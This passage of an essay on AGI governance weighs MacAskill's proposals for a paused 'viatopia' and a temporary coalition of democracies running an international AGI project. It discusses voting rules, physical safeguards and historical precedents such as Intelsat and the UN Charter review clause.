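The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Many separate courts and governments can protect free speech, which helps people change everything else. Only a body with power over every country could cap national populations, and it would have to judge whether each country was too strong. If some rules must stay fixed, the safest are those that don't need a single enforcer.

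MacAskill also thinks that fixing such rules openly would calm a race, because people would have less reason to hurry if they knew that nobody could lock in their values. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, replies that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without its consent. Preserving a variety of open-minded values is different from tolerating closed-minded people who don't want moral experiments. Schliesser expects such people to feel ignored and to resist. A reflection that provoked this resistance would need more force to continue, which would bring it closer to the regime Hanson describes.

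### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill has since moved to a more general idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses "viatopia" for a halfway stage at which society is heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection is one proposal for such a stage. MacAskill compares viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know which way to go.

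MacAskill rejects fixed utopias, as Popper did, but he thinks Popper's alternative of solving the most urgent problem first gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A government couldn't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser and more secure.

He suggests aiming for things that would be useful whatever people later decide to do, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments to win. Hardly anyone would object to this list, though it leaves the difficult trade-offs open. The last item is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. This raises Hanson's question again, because somebody has to maintain that stability, and it must be possible to remove them if they misuse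 that power.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes approaching such a state in short steps. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month, then decide whether it needed another. It might also invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI, which could be temporary, lasting a year. This is the reverse of lock-in escape velocity because each short period of reflection helps people see whether they need a longer one.

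Such a pause ends unless people renew it, so a minority with a veto could end it but couldn't prolong it, which is the reverse of Hanson's problem. Short renewal periods also make a long reflection unlikely. If each monthly renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, the pause has about a 0.2 percent chance of lasting ten years.

The periods could get longer instead. If each were twice as long as the one before, 13 renewals would carry the pause past 1,300 years, and the chance of getting that far would be about 51 percent. But the thirteenth renewal alone would bind the world for almost 700 years. A commenter on MacAskill's post described the lengthening constitutions as a gradual slide into lock-in. Capping the length of each renewal would reduce this problem but make the pause more fragile.

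A leader that paused alone would also eventually lose its lead. The American lead over China has averaged about seven months, so a one-month pause with six one-month extensions would use it up if Chinese labs kept working.

### When the first AGI project rules by default

Coordination may matter even if nobody wants a reflection. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

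The project must first decide what its AGI will obey. The obvious choice is to give its governing board the final say, including the right to change the AI's constitution. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the board would control a superintelligence and might be able to use it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. The board could share its power, for example by publishing the model, but it wouldn't have to.

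How likely an AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how well the project can manage without outsiders, and who runs it. A company is the least likely to do so, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No government stands above a national project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the model. A coalition that included the main chip suppliers would be harder to stop.

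MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless think the prospect of accidental world government is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies. Company boards aren't designed to control political power, whereas elected governments have at least been tested at it. If one government in the coalition turned authoritarian, the others could also restrain it. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt the United States would accept a project run by every country. They also cite a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, 31 percent thought so.

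The arrangement would be temporary, because people could design a much better permanent one after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. Each country's voting power would be fixed in the meantime, because a country might otherwise win control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The essay acknowledges that fixed weights would become unfair if real populations changed a great deal. That would be a further reason to renegotiate, but the countries with too many votes would benefit from keeping the existing weights.

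They present all this as unfinished work and argue only that the prospect of a world government makes these features more attractive.

### How strong are the coalition's checks?

The case for several governments rests partly on a calculation in the notes to the forum copy of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. In it, each country has a 20 percent chance of having a leader who would try to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would have to cooperate, and their intentions are independent, the risk is only 0.16 percent (0.2^4).

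A commenter answered that the failures might not be independent, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their fellow citizens. If a world government were at stake, every national election might become a contest between the same two international movements. If one authoritarian movement had a 5 percent chance of winning in all four countries, the risk would be at least 5 percent, about 30 times the original figure.

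The number of leaders who must cooperate also depends on the rules. MacAskill drafted a set of rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

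By the same arithmetic, the risk is 20 percent for any decision that the United States can make alone and almost zero for one that needs six independent leaders, so it matters a great deal which decisions fall into each group. The draft's list of major decisions doesn't mention who may use a new model inside the project before its release, when a small group could most easily use it to seize power.

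The share rules may contain another gap. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the project but wouldn't get votes. If they bought the full 23 percent and those shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two thirds. The only check left would be the requirement that the other founders agree, which the draft treaty's voting clause omits.

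MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the AI, and unlocking it would take at least six founders. These safeguards would make it harder for the United States to seize the project soon after AGI was built. They would be less useful later, once the AI had designed factories and weapons that worked without those data centres. The switch would also let any single founder, or a hacker, halt the project.

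The project would first speed up AI development, funding training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause at dangerous moments. MacAskill says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for that control. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, though not as a founder. But a government that doubted the promise would see its rivals combining to pull decisively ahead, and might steal the model or attack before they succeeded.

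Forethought has also published the opposite view, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper finds the overall effect of merging Western projects very uncertain, but tentatively concludes that a merger would be harmful because it would concentrate power. Rival labs have the skill to expose one another's misconduct, and competition pushes them to sell good AI to everyone else. A single project could promise to be open and to let many firms sell its services, but it could break those promises without losing customers to a rival. Merging might also lead China to speed up, which would cancel much of the time gained.

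The 2024 paper asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it became immensely powerful. The later draft partly answers this with split keys and foreign data centres, which are stronger safeguards than promises. These protect the members from one another, but they don't protect the rest of the world from the members acting together. However, *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that many separate developers may find it harder to keep safety standards high.

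### Would a temporary government step down?

MacAskill's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under interim agreements, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never hold less than 50.5 percent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Important decisions also needed some allied votes, though members made most decisions unanimously.

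The interim agreements required a new negotiation, which started in 1969. The terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. So a dominant country kept its promise to give up control of an important technology.

It had good reasons to do so. American officials had always expected their technical lead to shrink, and wanted control mainly for the early choices, such as what kind of satellite to use. By 1973 they had made those choices. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations, and it couldn't have used its satellites to force them. A country that controlled superintelligence might expect its lead to grow, and might not need other countries' help. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade in that case,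 and leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

The United Nations is a less encouraging precedent. Finkelstein's *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* explains that many states at the founding conference feared domination by the five great powers. They won a provision that put a conference to review the Charter on the agenda after ten years. In 1955, the US State Department wanted a decision in principle to hold the conference, with the date and place left open. The General Assembly did much the same, and the conference has never met. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* argues that a temporary compromise has become a permanent hierarchy. Several governments, including Romania's, have recently called for the review.

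The difference lies partly in the terms. Intelsat's agreements obliged the United States to convene the talks. The UN's members had promised only to consider a conference, and no amendment could take effect unless all five great powers ratified it. The draft for AGI sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. That is better than the UN's provision but doesn't settle what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. If the interim rules continue, whoever benefits from them can wait, whereas the leading member has a reason to negotiate if the project would otherwise have to shut down or give every member a full copy of its AI.

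Even a clear time limit works only while somebody can enforce it. Roman dictators took office in emergencies for up to six months, and for about three centuries they gave up power on time. Sulla later took the office without a limit, backed by an army loyal to him, and resigned anyway. Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. The office had long been safe because dictators depended on other Romans to fight for them, and AI could remove that dependence.

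### Which arrangement is safest?

The question of what would stop a coalition from abusing its power also applies to the companies and states that would otherwise race.

| Arrangement | Who could abuse it? | Who could stop them? | When would a mistake show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies and states | Whoever gains a long lead | Rivals that keep pace | Early for bad policies, because people can compare; late for harmful changes that help competitors win |
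| One national project | Its government or its director | Courts and voters at home, threats from abroad | Late, if outsiders can't test its AI |
| A temporary coalition of democracies | Its largest member, or several leaders together | The other members, while their vetoes still work | Earlier, if members inspect one another's work |
| A worldwide ban on a few technologies | Inspectors, or a state that cheats | National governments, which keep their own forces | Early if cheating needs large data centres |
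| A pause on all irreversible change | The enforcers, or a minority with a veto | Almost nobody after a few generations | Very late, because nobody would be living differently |

The last arrangement looks worst on every count, so Hanson's argument succeeds against a comprehensive pause. It is much weaker against a narrow or short ban, and he grants that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

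The choice between a coalition and continued competition is closer. Let L be the chance that somebody gains decisive power without coordination, and u the chance that they then entrench themselves. Let C be the chance that a coalition gains such power, and r the chance that it refuses to give it up. If entrenchment is equally bad in both cases, the coalition carries less risk of it when

C × r < L × u.

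Suppose u is 50 percent and the coalition is certain to gain decisive power. If L is 80 percent, the coalition is safer as long as r is below 40 percent. If L is 10 percent, r must be below 5 percent, and the history of temporary arrangements doesn't justify that much trust. Entrenched rule by several democracies might be less harmful than rule by one person, because they would hold more varied moral views and have to compromise. If rule by the democracies were half as bad, the limits on r would double to 80 and 10 percent.

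Even if a coalition kept its word and gave up its power, the old competition could start again. To prevent that, the coalition would have to leave something lasting in place, such as widespread defences, a way to verify treaties or a fair division of space. MacAskill's paradox therefore applies to temporary governments as well.

A coalition is more attractive when leads are long and defences are weak, because somebody would probably come to dominate anyway, and several elected governments would probably be better than one director or president. The case for leaving power dispersed is stronger when leads are short and defences are strong. No single actor could then easily win, so a merger would create the main danger it was meant to prevent.

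The mixed cases call for other kinds of coordination. If attack is easy but leads are short, every power fears a first strike, and a joint project that excluded some of them might provoke one. Limits that all sides can verify would be safer. If defence is strong but one country has a long lead, others have time to respond, and they could use their control over chipmaking equipment to bargain for access to the leader's AI.

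Governments may have to choose before they know which case they are in. A coalition formed after a sudden jump in AI would be hasty, and the leader might no longer need partners. One formed too early could concentrate power that would otherwise have stayed dispersed. Drafting the terms in advance, without merging anything, reduces both dangers, and MacAskill gives this as a reason for working out the details now. The 2024 paper similarly favors measures that would help whether there is one project or several.
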